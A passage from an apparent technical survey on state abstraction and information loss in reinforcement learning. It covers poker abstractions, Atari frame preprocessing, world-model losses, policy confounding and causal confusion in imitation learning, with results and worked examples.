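| The 2011 Hyperborean program, 5.8 billion information sets | 104 | 41 |

Both columns use the same buckets, so most of the exploitability in the first column was a learning gap. The buckets allowed much better strategies, but the solver did not find them. With only two buckets per round, CFR-BR reached an exploitability of 218 mbb, lower than most of the 2010 programs, and its strategy fits on a floppy disk. The exploitability that remains after CFR-BR has converged is the policy-class gap, which only better buckets can reduce.

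Strategies with this protection do worse against ordinary opponents. The CFR-BR strategies lost 17 to 26 mbb per game to CFR strategies with the same buckets. They also lost more than the CFR strategies did to a program with an abstraction a hundred times larger.

### Forgetting earlier rounds on purpose

The first two abstractions in that table are nearly the same size, at 57 million information sets, but they differ in what the program remembers. A program with perfect recall remembers its bucket from every earlier round, so with ten buckets per round it has to distinguish 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 sequences of buckets by the river. A program with imperfect recall forgets the earlier buckets, though not the betting, and can use nearly that many buckets to describe its present hand. In this comparison, imperfect recall was better with both training methods, and with CFR-BR it cut exploitability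 by about a third.

A game with imperfect recall, where players forget things they once knew, may also lack a Nash equilibrium. Kroer and Sandholm note that forgetting makes the likelihood of each merged situation depend on the player's own earlier choices, as with the merged doors.

They do prove a bound on the damage for a certain class of games. The proof pairs up the outcomes that can follow two merged information sets, and requires the other players' actions to be the same in each pair. It then measures three differences: in payoffs (R), in the probabilities of later chance events (P), and in how likely the player is to be in each of the states within the set (D). An equilibrium of the small game is exploitable in the full game by at most the sum of

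2(P + R) + D

over the player's decisions along a line of play, with each term weighted by the probability of reaching it. Because of the weighting, a pair of aces counts as close to a pair of kings and far from a pair of twos. An earlier bound used the largest payoff difference for any opposing hand, and so treated both pairs as equally far from aces.

Like the single-agent bounds, the guarantee can be loose. In experiments on a small dice version of poker, the bound ranged from about right to roughly a hundred times too large. Deciding whether an abstraction of a given size can meet a given bound is NP-complete, even for one player and a game tree of height two.

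### What goes missing when all card history goes

Programs with imperfect recall usually discard all earlier information about the cards. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calculates the maximum number of different hands such a method can distinguish. On the river, no more cards are to come, so the method can describe a hand only by how often it would win, tie or lose against the possible opposing hands. Many different hands have the same win, tie and loss frequencies.

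| Stage | Distinct hands | Distinguishable without history | Distinguishable with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Flop | 1,286,792 | 1,137,132 | 1,241,210 |
| Turn | 55,190,538 | 2,337,912 | 42,040,233 |
| River | 2,428,287,420 | 20,687 | 638,585,633 |

The first column counts hands that differ only by a swap of suits as one hand. Without history, the number of distinguishable hands falls by 99 per cent between the turn and the river, when the pots are largest. More memory or computing power does not help, because a clustering method that uses only present and future odds cannot separate hands with identical odds.

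Leduc hold'em, a toy game with two jacks, two queens and two kings, shows what such a merger leaves out. Each player has one private card, and one shared card appears after the first round of betting. A jack with a queen on the table and a queen with a jack on the table each tie with one of the four possible opposing cards and lose to the other three, so the method merges them. Those odds are correct only if the opponent is equally likely to have any remaining card, which is no longer true after a round of betting. The merger also leaves out which private card the player had during the first round.

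These counts alone do not prove that keeping history is worth the many extra buckets it uses. In *KrwEmd*, Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore compared methods with equal numbers of buckets. They describe a hand by its chances of losing, tying and winning now and at each earlier stage. They compare two hands at each stage by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one set of chances into the other. Moving probability from a loss to a tie counts as one step, and from a loss to a win as two. They then add up the distances, with weights such as 16, 4 and 1 from the latest stage to the earliest, and cluster hands that are close together.

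Suppose two hands each win 70 per cent of the time now, but at the previous stage one won 70 per cent and the other 30 per cent, with no ties. Their distance is 0 for the present stage plus 4 × 0.4 × 2 = 3.2 for the previous one. A method that ignores history gives a distance of 0 and merges them.

The tests used a 40-card game with three rounds of betting. KrwEmd produced less exploitable strategies than the finest possible abstraction without history when both had the same number of buckets (3,957 in the last round), and it did so under every set of weights. With about a tenth as many buckets, it also beat both expected hand strength and the clustering method that the strongest no-limit programs had used. Weighting recent history more heavily than older history worked best. Fu and colleagues expect the advantage to carry over to full hold'em but did not test it there. Their results do not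 contradict the case for forgetting, because KrwEmd is itself a form of imperfect recall that keeps a rough summary of earlier odds instead of a full sequence of buckets.

### Features proposed by a language model

All these methods require a program that can calculate the odds of winning, which many games lack. *Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026) used a description of the game to prompt a language model, GPT-5.5, for features that matter for strategy, such as how easily a hand could fall behind as later cards are dealt. The model then scored every hand from 0 to 1 on each feature. A conventional program dropped redundant features and clustered the hands by their scores.

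The tests used two no-limit endgames starting from the turn, where exploitability can be computed exactly. With 20 buckets, strategies based on the language model's features were on average 1.28 times as exploitable as those based on expected hand strength. The ratio fell to 0.78 with 50 buckets and 0.38 with 100. Expected hand strength separates strong hands from weak ones, but adding buckets only divides the same scale more finely. It cannot separate a hand that is good now from one that is likely to improve if both have the same average. A standard method that also uses the spread of possible outcomes still did better than the language model's features at 50 buckets, with exploitability of 0.5 and 2.5 per cent of the pot in the two endgames, against 1.4 and 4.8 per cent.

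The language model could have been reproducing poker advice from its training data, so Li and Huang invented a betting game about rovers crossing unknown terrain. Each rover gets a large bonus on one of five terrains, so ranking rovers by average distance groups together rovers that excel on different terrains. The language model's features beat this ranking at every number of buckets and roughly matched the method that includes spread. In the poker endgames, two smaller models did worse than grouping by expected hand strength.

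### Solving again during play

Once the first bets and shared cards are known, the rest of the game is much smaller, so a program can drop its coarse buckets and solve what remains in finer detail. In chess this would be straightforward, because the best move depends only on the current state and what can follow. Brown and Sandholm use a coin game in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* to explain why poker is harder.

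Player 1 sees a coin toss and either sells the coin or plays. Selling is worth 0.50 after heads and −0.50 after tails. If player 1 plays, player 2 guesses the side, and player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. Player 2 should guess heads 25 per cent of the time, which makes playing worth the same as selling after either result. If the two sale values are swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75 per cent of the time, even though the guessing game has not changed. To determine player 2's strategy, a description of the position therefore has to include what player 1 gave up to reach it.

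The obvious method assumes that the opponent has followed the original coarse solution so far. Suppose that solution has player 1 play 75 per cent of the time with heads and 50 per cent with tails. A coin that is played is then more likely to be heads, so player 2 always guesses heads. Player 1 can respond by selling every head and playing every tail, for an average of 0.75 instead of 0. Safe methods prevent this by adding an option to the game they solve that lets the opponent leave, for each hidden card or coin, with what they would have earned against the original strategy. A new strategy that gave the opponent more than this would be worse than the old one, so the solver avoids it.

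| Exploitability (mbb per hand) | Small flop game | Large flop game | Turn game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coarse strategy | 91 | 41 | 346 |
| Re-solved, assuming the opponent followed it | 6 | 397 | 79 |
| Re-solved with the basic safe method | 54 | 23 | 252 |
| Re-solved with a refined method | 23 | 10 | 73 |

The unsafe method did best in the first game but made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable in the second. The refined method in the last row also accounts for better options the opponent passed up earlier. It loses the strict guarantee because it relies on estimated values, but it improved on the coarse strategy in all three games.

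Re-solving also removes another form of aliasing. No-limit programs usually plan for a few bet sizes and treat any other bet as one of these, so a bet of 101 dollars counts as 100. In a test where the opponent could use one bet size the program had not planned for, a leading version of this rounding was exploitable for 1,465 mbb per hand. Re-solving the rest of the game after each unplanned bet reduced this to between 119 and 150.

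Brown and Sandholm used these techniques in Libratus, which beat four top professionals at no-limit hold'em by 147 mbb per hand over 120,000 hands. Like the 2010 tournament results, the match measured how well a program did against particular opponents. Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability only in the smaller games.

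## Atari from frames: compression that loses small or blinking objects

Poker programmers choose which hands to merge, but in video games much of the merging of states happens in image processing before learning begins, and a designer can easily overlook it. The usual tests are games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The console's 128 bytes of memory fully describe the state of a game, but an agent normally receives only the screen, which has 210 × 160 pixels and refreshes 60 times a second.

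Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to play from the screen by Q-learning, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They recognised that a single screen does not fully identify the state, and used a function φ to turn the history into a smaller input. Each step of φ can map different situations to the same output.

| Step | What it does | What it can merge |
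|---|---|---|
| Grey scale | Replaces 128 colours with levels of brightness | Objects that differ in colour but not in brightness |
| Shrinking to 110 × 84 | Makes each new pixel cover about 3.6 old ones | Screens that differ only in a tiny or faint object |
| Cropping to 84 × 84 | Removes 26 of the 110 rows | Screens that differ only outside the playing area |
| Frame skipping | Passes on every fourth frame and repeats the last action in between | Histories that differ only in the skipped frames |
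| Stacking | Joins the last four frames passed on | Histories that differ only further back |

The first and last frames in a stack are 12 frames apart, so the network's input covers a fifth of a second.

Mnih and colleagues also counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1 during training. This may be an error in the objective, separate from any error in the state, because large and small rewards of the same sign then count equally.

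### Lasers that blink

In Space Invaders, the enemies' lasers disappeared from the input when the agent received only every fourth frame. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) explains that the console's limited hardware makes some objects blink, and that the lasers appear only on every second frame. If the console draws them on odd frames, an agent that receives frames 0, 4, 8 and 12 never sees them.

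Mnih and colleagues noticed the problem and gave the network every third frame in this game. Frames 0, 3, 6 and 9 alternate between even and odd, so two of the four show the shots. This was the only setting they changed between games. As a general fix, DeepMind's 2015 version of DQN combines each frame with the one before it, taking the higher value for each pixel.

Stacking more frames or giving the network a better memory would not have helped, because the shots, which the designer had seen, were missing from every frame the network received.

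Skipping frames can still be worthwhile. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents learn substantially better policies with skipping on many Atari games, in some cases with skips as long as 180 frames, or three seconds. Fewer decisions per game make learning easier, which can outweigh the loss of control. But the best skip length depends on the game, and a skip of 30 works very badly in Breakout.

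### Velocity and flickering screens

One frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not whether it is approaching the agent's paddle or leaving it. Hausknecht and Stone looked through the 49 games that the 2015 DQN played and could not identify any that were still partially observable when the input was four frames (*Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, 2015).

They therefore made harder, flickering versions of the games, in which a coin toss at each step decides whether the agent receives the screen or a blank. An agent needs at least two visible screens to estimate velocity. A stack of four screens has fewer than two visible ones 31 per cent of the time, and a stack of ten about 1 per cent of the time.

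In flickering Pong, Hausknecht and Stone compared a DQN that received ten stacked frames with a deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN). The DRQN receives one frame at a time and carries information forward in an LSTM, a network layer with memory. They trained the DRQN over spans of ten steps, so both networks had the same history to learn from. On Pong's scale of −21 to 21, the DRQN averaged 12.1 and the DQN −9.9, although the DQN's input nearly always contained enough to work out the ball's velocity. As in Gözel's experiment with stacked observations, having the information did not ensure that the network learned to use it.

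Pong was an exception. Across ten flickering games, the only other statistically significant difference favored the DQN, which scored 1,686 in Beam Rider against the DRQN's 618. On nine unmodified games, the DRQN was clearly better in Frostbite (2,875 against 519) and clearly worse in Beam Rider (3,269 against 6,923). Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence has no systematic advantage over stacking frames during training. But when they trained both kinds of network on normal screens and tested them on flickering ones, the recurrent networks kept more of their original scores.

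### Small objects in a reconstruction loss

Many later agents learn their own compression as part of a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond so that the agent can practise inside it. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, built one called DreamerV2. Its encoder turns each 64 × 64 frame into a compact code, and a decoder tries to redraw the frame from the code. The loss for a frame x and its reconstruction x̂ is, up to a constant,

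½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

with one term for each pixel. A ball that fills one pixel affects one term in 4,096. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, leaving a white ball out of a black background adds ½ to the loss, the same as an error of 1/64 in every pixel.

Keeping the ball in the code also adds a penalty to the loss, with a weight of 0.1, for information that the model could not predict from earlier frames. If the model cannot predict the ball's position at all, specifying one of 4,096 pixels takes up to ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats, so the penalty can reach 0.83, more than the 0.5 by which drawing the ball reduces the loss. The penalty is much smaller once the model can track a ball on a predictable course, but training may not reach that point.

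Hafner and colleagues suggest that something like this happened in Video Pinball, where the ball occupies a single pixel. DreamerV2 scored 41,860, compared with 16,257 for random play and 466,895 for Rainbow, a leading agent of the time that had no world model. The researchers did not test this explanation, for instance by enlarging the ball. Scores in other games give it mixed support. DreamerV2 beat Rainbow by 312 to 120 in Breakout, which also depends on a small ball, but lost by 7,800 to 57,909 in Star Gunner, for which Hafner and colleagues offer no such explanation.

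Despite this weakness, reconstruction was the most useful part of the encoder's training. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the image loss from shaping the code, scores fell in 51 of 55 games. When they did the same with the reward loss, scores fell in 22 games and rose in 15.

*Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) compares two world models trained on the same 100,000 frames per game. The older one, IRIS, converts each frame into discrete codes and predicts the next codes. In four successive frames it generated for Asterix, an enemy turned into a reward, back into an enemy and into a reward again. Only a few pixels changed, but they determine whether the agent should approach the object or avoid it.

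DIAMOND, the model by Alonso and colleagues, has no such codes. It generates the next frame directly by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. The DIAMOND frames in their comparison had none of these inconsistencies, and in Breakout the score rose by the correct seven points when a red brick broke.

They then trained agents inside DIAMOND, using about two hours of real play per game, and compared the agents' scores with the published scores for IRIS.

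| Game | With IRIS | With DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 854 | 3,699 |
| Breakout | 84 | 133 |
| Road Runner | 9,615 | 20,673 |
| Battle Zone | 13,074 | 4,702 |
| Demon Attack | 2,034 | 288 |

Alonso and colleagues credit the gains in the first three games to better visual details, since the agents were otherwise similar. The last two rows show that more faithful images do not guarantee a better policy.

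DIAMOND's loss is also a squared error over pixels, so a loss that weights objects by area is not enough on its own to erase small ones. They are most at risk when this loss is combined with a code too small to hold the whole frame. DIAMOND can still lose information over time, because it conditions only on a short stack of past frames. In a version trained on the shooting game Counter-Strike, walking up to a wall could cause the model to generate a different weapon or part of the map.

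### Three targets for a learned code

Reconstruction requires a code to preserve everything visible, whether or not it matters to the task. Two other training targets are more selective.

The first is value equivalence. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calls two models value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions, if they give the same Bellman updates for all of them. As these sets grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). The best-known example of the approach is MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. It learns its own model of the game, trained to predict rewards, values and the moves its search would choose, but not the next frame.

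The other is self-prediction, where the code has to predict the next code instead of the next image. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, compare all these targets in one framework. An encoder that maps a history h to a code z is self-predictive if

E[r | h, a] = R(z, a) and P(z′ | h, a) = P(z′ | z, a),

so that the code and the action predict the reward and the next code as well as the full history does. The second condition is useless alone, because an encoder that gives every history the same code satisfies it perfectly. Ni and colleagues prove that correct optimal action values can take the place of the reward condition, because the expected reward then follows from

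E[r | h, a] = Q(z, a) − γ E[max Q(z′, a′)].

| Target | Must preserve | May drop | Sufficient for the best policy if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the current frame | Everything in the frame | Anything the frame does not show, such as velocity | Reconstruction is exact and the frame is a Markov state |
| Self-prediction, with rewards or values | Whatever affects rewards or later codes | Scenery and noise that never affect rewards | The conditions hold for every history and action |
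| Value equivalence | Whatever affects the values of the chosen policies | Details of the future that leave those values unchanged | The values are right for every deterministic policy |

When a single frame is not a Markov state, exact reconstruction is still sufficient if the code is also self-predictive. A code that meets both conditions can also predict the next observation. This is a stricter requirement than self-prediction, which corresponds to the top level of the earlier hierarchy of abstractions.

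All of these guarantees assume that training succeeds completely. An exact solution to any of the three has to represent a ball that determines the reward, but an approximate solution can leave it out.

Ni and colleagues tested the trade-off by adding up to 256 random numbers to the observations in simulated control tasks. Encoders trained to predict the next observation deteriorated much faster than self-predictive ones, which did not have to model the noise. In 20 grid-world tasks with clean observations and rare rewards, predicting observations worked best, followed by self-prediction and then learning from reward alone. Ni and colleagues recommend choosing the prediction target to suit the task, but their experiments did not include games played from pixels.

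Self-predictive training can also drift towards giving different histories nearly the same code, which makes the code useless. The encoder produces both the prediction's input and its target, so it can reduce the error by making the target simpler. In the control tasks, treating the target as fixed during each update mostly prevented this.

### When the policy or the reward changes

MuZero learns from games played by its own policy. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) connects MuZero's loss to value equivalence for that policy, but this connection doesn't show how well the model evaluates other policies. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) investigated this with 80 trained agents: 30 each for the simple control tasks Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 for Breakout.

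For short sequences of actions, they compared the total reward predicted by the model with the total in the real game. The error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, since a search can't recognise a better policy if the model gives it the wrong value.

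MuZero's search normally favours moves to which its policy network gives high probability. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The guidance keeps the search close to situations where the model is accurate, but it also makes large improvements harder to find. These tests measured the encoder and the predicted dynamics together, so they do not show how much of the error comes from information the encoder leaves out.

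He and colleagues did not change the rewards, but a simple example shows what could happen if the rewards did change. Suppose a game has red and blue fruit that move alike and are worth one point each. A value-trained code can merge the colours, and so can a self-predictive one. If the reward for blue fruit then changes to minus one point, an agent that keeps the old code has to treat both kinds the same. With equal numbers of each, it can average no more than zero points, whereas an agent that sees colour can collect only the red fruit. A code that reconstructs the frame exactly would still contain the colour. Retraining the encoder on the new rewards would also solve the problem, because the frames still show the difference.

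### Choosing which frames to keep

A stack of recent frames discards the oldest one whether or not it matters. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adaptive Stacking, which lets the agent choose what to discard from a memory with k slots. At each step the agent picks an action in the game and one stored observation to delete, and the new observation takes the free slot. The same rewards train both choices. The method resembles the external memory bits of Peshkin and colleagues, but the agent stores whole observations.

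In one version of the T-maze, a green or red signal shows which way to turn, and the corridor is grey. If the signal is green, an agent with two memory slots can keep that observation and delete the previous grey one at every step, so it reaches the junction with "green" and "junction" in memory. Frame stacking needs L + 2 slots for a corridor of length L.

The small memory merges different positions in the corridor. Suppose the reward is three, two or one discounted steps away from three of these positions, with γ = 0.9, so their true values are 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9. The memory holds "green" and "grey" at all three, so they share an estimate of about 0.81. Merging them does no harm, because walking on is the right action at each one.

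Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that learning from complete returns still finds the best policy if the memory has enough slots. For bootstrapped learning, their proof also requires all histories that share a memory to have the same value. They say that mazes like this one meet this condition, but the three values above show that this is strictly true only without discounting. Q-learning still did as well with two slots as with a stack long enough to cover the whole maze.

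In another test, agents trained for a million steps in a maze of length 16 and were then tested in one of length 1,000,000. Agents with two adaptive slots solved the longer maze every time, while those that stacked 16 frames failed with all three network types, including an LSTM.

The other tasks included a Rubik's cube with one face visible at a time and a robot arm whose target appears for two steps out of every 50. Adaptive Stacking had a higher success rate on each task than a frame stack of the same size. On the robot arm task, Adaptive Stacking with four slots also beat a stack of 50 frames, although this task does not meet the condition for bootstrapping.

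These tasks suit the method because only a few observations matter. In most of the tests, the researchers also set the number of slots to the minimum they knew was enough, but a designer facing a new task would not know that number. With a fixed number of slots, the agent was more likely to lose the cue in longer mazes. A better choice of frames also cannot restore what preprocessing has removed. In Space Invaders with the original frame skip, every frame the agent could choose would lack the lasers.

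## Grid worlds and robot arms: variables that seem redundant during training

In Space Invaders, a designer's frame skip removed the lasers from the network's input. A network can also learn to discard part of the state even when its input contains everything it needs. This happens when a variable stops making a difference along the route the agent usually takes. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this problem policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

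### A signal that the agent's position replaces

Their main example is a version of the T-maze with a green or purple signal at the start and two goals at the right-hand end. The goal that matches the signal gives a reward of 1, the other gives −1, and each step on the way gives −0.1. The agent observes its location at each step but the signal only at the start. Its input is a stack of past observations, so the signal remains available later.

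Early in training the agent wanders and can reach the same cell after either signal, so it has to use the signal to choose a goal. Later it settles on two separate routes, an upper one after green and a lower one after purple. From then on, it visits upper cells only after a green signal. A policy that, after the first move, depends only on location earns exactly as much as one that also uses the signal.

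In Suau and colleagues' worked example, the agent reaches the goal at step 8 with a return of 0.2, after losing 0.8 to step penalties. They then put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from one route to the other. After a green signal, the agent now slips onto the lower route, continues to the purple goal and ends with a return of about −1.8. An agent that still used the signal could cross back, at a penalty of 0.1 per step. The original maze allows all of these moves, but the agent stopped making them once it had found its two routes.

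To check that the network had dropped the signal, Suau and colleagues switched only the signal in its input. After 10,000 training steps, the switch clearly affected the agent's choice near the upper goal. By 100,000 steps that effect had disappeared, and the signal influenced only the first move.

### Markov under one policy

A Markov representation must predict rewards and next compressed states correctly for every state and action. Suau and colleagues call a representation φ π-Markov if it does so for the states that a policy π visits and the actions π takes there. In the maze, signal and location together are Markov. Location alone is π-Markov after the first move for an agent that keeps to its two routes, but not for one that wanders. For a policy that never moves, even a φ that gives the same output for every state is π-Markov.

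A π-Markov representation never needs more variables than the smallest Markov one, and it sometimes needs fewer. Suau and colleagues prove that whenever it needs fewer, the policy has confounded it, meaning that for some state and action

R^π(φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(φ(s)), a),

or that the same inequality holds for the next compressed state. The left side is the reward in the situations that π brings about. The "do" on the right means placing the agent in any state with that compressed state, whether or not π would ever reach it. At the green goal, the left side is always 1, while the right side is 1 or −1 depending on the signal.

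The policy can also make an irrelevant variable look useful. If every episode starts in the same place and the agent always makes the same moves, the time step alone identifies its position, so the agent can use the time step to choose its actions. Suau and colleagues offer this interpretation of earlier reports that game-playing agents relied on the timer or on background clouds.

As with the push and pull doors, merging two histories doesn't lower the training return if the policy reaches only one of them, so the problem can't be detected from that return. Suau and colleagues tested agents in three grid worlds, using both the original environment and a modified version that forced the agents off their usual route. Agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO) at first improved in both versions, then got worse in the modified one as they committed to a single route.

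DQN avoided this decline because it learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that included its earlier, more varied behaviour. When the researchers cut the buffer from 100,000 steps to 10,000, the problem appeared in the T-maze too. Replacing 20 per cent of PPO's actions with random ones prevented it there, but random actions were not enough in another grid world, Key2Door. Suau and colleagues leave open how often policy confounding occurs in realistic tasks.

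### Why subtracting an average helps

In Key2Door, an agent must fetch a key and then open a door at the right end of a corridor, beyond the last of seven cells numbered 0 to 6. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) uses a version in which the input shows both the agent's location and whether it has the key. The agent receives a reward of 1 for opening the door with the key, 0 for reaching the door without it, and −0.01 for each earlier step. Training episodes start in cell 2. The calculations below assume that the key is in cell 1, which is consistent with the published action values.

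The usual route takes seven moves and earns an undiscounted return of 0.94. On this route the agent always has the key from cell 3 onwards, so a policy that goes right from there whether or not it has the key also earns 0.94. If an episode starts in cell 6 instead, that policy walks to the door without the key and gets 0. A policy that still uses the key variable goes back for the key, takes eleven moves and gets 0.90.

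PPO belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods, which try out actions and change the probability of each one in proportion to a score. The score can be the action value Q or the advantage, which is Q minus the average value V of the compressed state. Let P be the share of visits to a compressed state in which the agent is in detailed state s and takes action a, and let Q̃ be the average value of the other state-action pairs there. Then V = PQ + (1 − P)Q̃, and the advantage is

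A = Q − V = (1 − P)(Q − Q̃).

More common pairs have smaller advantages. Suau calculates both scores in cell 6 for a φ that keeps only the location.

| In cell 6 | Q, random policy | Advantage, random policy | Q, policy 90% optimal | Advantage, policy 90% optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With key, go right | 1 | 0.305 | 1 | 0.006 |
| With key, go left | 0.662 | −0.033 | 0.950 | −0.044 |
| Without key, go right | 0 | −0.695 | 0 | −0.994 |
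| Without key, go left | 0.038 | −0.657 | 0.759 | −0.235 |

The last two columns describe an agent that picks the best action 90 per cent of the time and has the key on nearly all its visits to cell 6. If the score is Q, each of these visits strongly reinforces going right, while going right without the key has a score of 0 and changes nothing. If the score is the advantage, going right with the key has almost no effect, while the rare mistake of going right without it has a large effect.

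With unlimited data, both scores would give the same average update. The choice of score matters because training uses small batches, and at this stage the agent lacks the key in fewer than one in a thousand visits to cell 6. A batch with no such visit provides no training signal for keeping the key variable, and with Q as the score, it also strongly increases the policy's probability of going right.

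The experimental results matched this analysis in all three grid worlds. PPO trained on advantages did well in both the original and modified versions, while PPO trained on action values did badly in the modified ones. A simpler policy-gradient method gave similar results.

The PPO agents in *Bad Habits* had failed even though they used advantages. Suau suspected that the cause was a common implementation step that rescales the advantages in each batch. Agents trained with this step failed in the modified Key2Door. Larger batches helped agents trained on action values in two of the grid worlds but made little difference in the T-maze.

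The formula assumes that Q comes at least partly from actual returns, which depend on the full state. If a network estimated Q from the location alone, Q would be the same with and without the key, and the advantage could not distinguish the two cases. Varied routes may also explain the T-maze result. Agents trained on advantages kept using several routes to each goal, whereas those trained on action values settled on one. Varied routes keep the signal useful during training, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came directly from the reweighting.

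### Identical views in demonstrations

Many robots learn by behavioural cloning, in which a network learns from recorded demonstrations to predict the expert's next action. If identical camera views call for different actions, the network learns a mixture of them. For example, a robot might swap two objects by first parking one in a spare slot. If half the demonstrations swap in each direction, a view of the parked object does not show whether to move it left or right. A network trained on squared error would predict the average of the two moves, which matches neither. A diffusion policy, which generates actions the way DIAMOND generates frames, can represent both moves but has to pick between them at random.

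Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSSP*, define history-resolvable observation aliasing as the case where

P(A | H) ≠ P(A | O)

for a set of histories that has a positive probability of occurring. Here A is the expert's action, H the recorded history and O the current observation. An equivalent condition is that H carries information about A beyond what O provides. In the swapping example, H supplies one bit. The definition excludes identical views that call for the same action. It also excludes cases where the expert relied on something that the recorded history cannot reveal, since memory would not help a robot there.

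Their system, DSSP, compresses all observations so far into one code. It uses Mamba, a type of network that updates a fixed-size memory at each step and learns which inputs should change it. A diffusion policy then receives this code and the most recent observations, which provide the detail needed for precise movement. An extra loss trains the system to predict the next observation's code from the current code and action. This form of self-prediction helped slightly, raising average success on six long simulated tasks from 69.5 to 71.3 per cent.

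Guan and colleagues also tested DSSP on a real robot, with 20 trials per task. DP3, the main comparison, is a diffusion policy that uses the same type of 3D observations but only a short history.

| Task | What the view leaves out | DP3 | DSSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put two bottles in a basket | Whether the task is finished | 40% | 60% |
| Swap two objects | Where the parked object came from | 35% | 65% |
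| Tap a target three times, then return | How many taps are done | 15% | 85% |

The tapping result is close to what a simple calculation predicts. The view is nearly the same before each of the three taps and before the return, so the demonstrations tap in three out of four similar-looking situations. A policy that copied this mixture would tap exactly three times with probability (¾)³ × ¼, or about 11 per cent. DP3 succeeded 15 per cent of the time, and two other policies without long memory succeeded 10 and 25 per cent of the time. With so few trials the match could be partly luck, but DP3 tended to stop at the wrong point or tap too often. DSSP's remaining failures came mainly from locating, grasping or placing objects inaccurately.

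On 50 simulated two-armed tasks, many of which need little memory, the gain was smaller, from 55.2 to 62.3 per cent. More history did not help every network. On the six long tasks, Mamba improved from 53.0 per cent with ten past observations to 71.3 per cent with all of them, but a transformer used in its place fell from 68.0 to 66.0 per cent.

Guan and colleagues prove that access to the history never raises the lowest achievable imitation loss, and lowers it exactly when this kind of aliasing is present. They add that the theorem concerns loss on the expert's data and does not guarantee better control. A robot acting on its own soon produces histories that no expert would produce.

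### Copying the last action

A policy with a lower imitation loss can behave worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that receives the whole camera image can predict braking from the light, although the light is an effect of braking. If the dashboard is covered, the network has to predict braking from seeing a pedestrian in the road. Causal confusion is the mistake of relying on something that merely accompanies the expert's action rather than on its cause.

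"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reproduces the problem by adding the expert's previous action to the input in several games and control tasks. In Pong, this lowered the error on unseen demonstrations but also the score in play. The paper also cites an earlier simulated driving experiment that compared networks with and without the car's past positions.

| | With history | Without history |
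|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied the most common form, which they call the copycat problem, in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. For example, a 200-frame recording might show a driver waiting at a red light and then pulling away. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong in only one frame, so its accuracy is 99.5 per cent. On the road, the policy repeats its own previous action, so once it stops, it never moves again. A policy can often work out the last action from two successive frames, so the problem can arise even if the designer never includes actions in the input.

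This problem is the opposite of aliasing in one respect, because the input contains too much information instead of too little. But it resembles policy confounding, because a pattern that holds under the policy that produced the data breaks under another. The pattern here comes from the expert's habits, rather than from the agent's own as in the T-maze.

Wen and colleagues tested six simulated robots whose observations included joint positions but not velocities, so a single frame left out part of the state. Giving the policies two frames improved the reward in five of the six tasks. But the cloned policies still repeated themselves more than the expert did. In every task, their next action was easier to predict from their previous actions than the expert's was.

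To fix this, Wen and colleagues trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal code, and trained the code to make that recovery fail. The second network also received the next action, so the code only had to lose information about the previous action that could not be inferred from the next one.

| Average reward | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with the remedy | Expert |
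|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

In a fourth task, Hopper, one version of the remedy raised the reward from 293 to 683, even though it made the error in predicting the expert's next action about ten times larger. Choosing the policy by its test error would therefore have selected the worse one. The remedy did not significantly improve performance when the input was images.

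### Robot policies with longer memories

More recent diffusion policies can have the opposite fault. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of repetition. Older policies trained by regression depended on their previous actions more than the experts did, but diffusion policies depended on them far less, even with long histories in the input. Torne and colleagues therefore trained the policy to predict its past actions as well as future ones, which preserves the kind of information that Wen and colleagues had tried to remove.

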